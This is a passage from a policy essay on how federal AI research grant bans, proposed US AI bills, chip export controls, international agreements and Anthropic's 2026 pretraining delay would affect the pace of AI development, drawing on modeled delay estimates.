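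At first, a ban might help AI companies. University researchers who lost their grants could take company jobs, as many young scientists did after the Vietnam-era defense cuts. About 70 percent of new AI PhDs in North America were already going into industry in 2022. The ban would hurt companies later, when universities had trained fewer students and produced fewer results that companies could build on.

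### Where public money still matters

A ban would remove the federal grants that pay some doctoral students in AI. Some could find company internships or foundation fellowships, but a company has little reason to train people who may later work for a rival. Others would choose a different subject, which would not affect companies until those students would have finished their degrees.

Public money also sustains unpopular approaches. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which gets much of its money from governments, began a small program on neural networks under Geoffrey Hinton, when few researchers expected much from them. In 2012 Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest with a network they had trained on two graphics cards, and Google hired all three the next year. An American grant ban would not have stopped the Canadian program, but it could stop a similar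 idea that began in an American university.

Academic scientists have much less computing power than the leading companies. Britain's Isambard-AI, a £225 million public supercomputer that came into full service in 2025, has about 5,400 AI chips. Elon Musk's company xAI built a cluster with 100,000 in 2024. Academics cannot match the largest company models with a machine like Isambard-AI, but they can train smaller ones and experiment on models that others have released. In the United States, NSF began a pilot program in 2024 that gives researchers computing time, some of which companies donate. A ban that covered computing would be a serious loss for these researchers but barely affect a company with its own data centers.

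Funding restrictions might slow safety research more than the research that worries people. In 2023 NSF and private donors started a $20 million program on the safety of systems that learn from data, and in 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute launched an international fund of about £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under human control. These sums are tiny compared with what companies spend on R&D, but much safety research takes place in universities and nonprofits. Scientists often have to experiment on advanced models to find out whether the models are safe. A rule against funding "advanced AI research" could therefore stop a university from testing a model for dangerous behavior, while the company that built the model could still train the next one.

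An exemption for safety research would help, but it would be hard to define, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to customers. Cautious administrators might reject borderline projects, as universities may do under the pathogen policy.

Governments' lead in funding is clearest for uses of AI in biology, such as designing medicines. *Federal funding underpins American research across 'hot' AI + bio research clusters*, by Batalis, covers 15 fast-growing groups of papers on such subjects. Governments were by far the leading funders of the 9,109 papers with funding information. NIH and NSF supported thousands of them, and China's National Natural Science Foundation was the largest funder worldwide.

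These counts probably overstate the public share somewhat. Only about a third of the papers had any funding information, and salaried company scientists may have no grant to acknowledge. But company work in this area depends on public research. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on a public archive of structures that scientists had spent decades measuring, often with government grants. If a ban covered AI in biology, s would be much higher than for the leading chatbots, and China would be well placed to continue the work.

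In the short run, a grant ban would mainly weaken AI research outside companies. It would slow company research only later and indirectly, by reducing the supply of trained people, basic ideas and public data. Before the ban had much effect on the most capable models, a government worried about those models would lose some of the independent experts it needs to check them.

### Why proposals to slow AI act on companies

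AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" as controlling when developers in a country or worldwide build AI above a certain level of capability. Because those developers can use their own money, proposals to slow them rely on laws, limits on access to chips, or agreements between companies or countries.

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major AI bills, none of which had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The bills would not override stronger state laws.

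| Bill | Who would test models | Main requirement | Direct limit on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet federal safety standards | Yes, on growth in capabilities or on inputs |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Government approval before release | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | No |

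Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would let a federal testing center limit how fast companies' models grow in capability, or the resources companies put into developing them, which could presumably include computing power. The center could also require meaningful human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think it could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions against other people.

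The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), also describes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. These powers would apply to a company whether its money came from customers, investors or the government, so in that respect the bill is much closer to a legal prohibition than to a funding restriction.

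The bill's main weakness is its timing. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would begin 18 months after passage, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, though they acknowledge that their modeling may contain errors. If the forecast is roughly right, the bill's limits on the pace of development would come too late to affect that step but could still affect later ones.

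Governments can also restrict access to chips, because only a few companies can design and make the most advanced ones. The United States has limited exports of such chips to China since 2022. A chip that nobody will sell to a company is harder to replace than a lost grant, which the company can make up with other money. Chips can still get past the limits, however. Hashim and colleagues report that in December 2026 members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, about the diversion of its chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang claimed he had not known about it.

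A third approach is an international agreement. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They point out that each company and country is under strong pressure not to slow down alone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an agreement led by the United States and China to limit the scale of AI training and stop dangerous research. Their proposal includes verification because the two sides do not trust each other.

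Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, has also suggested a way to slow or pause AI development globally, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The company thinks a pause would hold only if the leading developers took part and could show that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubts that the suggestion was a genuine call to slow down.

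### Anthropic's delay in 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic did slow one part of its work by itself. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large dataset. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. No incident had prompted the delay.

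Amodei considers a six-week delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026) calculates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Both can be right, because a six-week delay can eliminate much of a company's lead over its rivals while hardly changing when the technology arrives.

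Lifland's estimate comes from a model of how AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The model assumes that Anthropic's R&D continues during the six weeks, so the company can still improve its methods and use its existing models for research. The estimate of two to three days is therefore only about 5 to 7 percent of the 42-day delay. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The result is a forecast, and it depends on how much research can continue without a newly pretrained model.

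The same model gives larger effects for a rule that applies to every new AI model. Amodei proposes requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait.

| Measure | Modeled median delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks to automation of nearly all office work |
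| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months to the first of these, and 3.5–5 months to the second |

The last row assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements, which Lifland calls generous. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest model and estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay is longer than a single wait because the wait applies to each generation of models before it can help build the next. It is only a few months because researchers can meanwhile use the previous model, which is not much worse.

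Rivals limit how much any one company can delay a technology by stopping work. If the leader is one month ahead of the next company and stops all its work for six weeks, the second company develops the technology first, and it arrives one month late instead of six weeks. Similarly, in the race model described earlier, the pace falls only if one of the top two teams leaves, not if the leader merely becomes weaker.

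Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so if the United States slowed down for much longer than that, China could catch up unless it slowed down too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei supports talks with China and continued export controls but rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. Lifland expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI R&D as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious about a deal. He and Amodei disagree more about how much time safety requires than about the size of the lead.

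Anthropic's delay also differs from a public funding restriction because the company postponed its own project and kept the money and staff, which it could use for other research in the meantime. No one had a lost grant to replace, so the modeled effect of two to three days is not evidence of the value of r in AI research.
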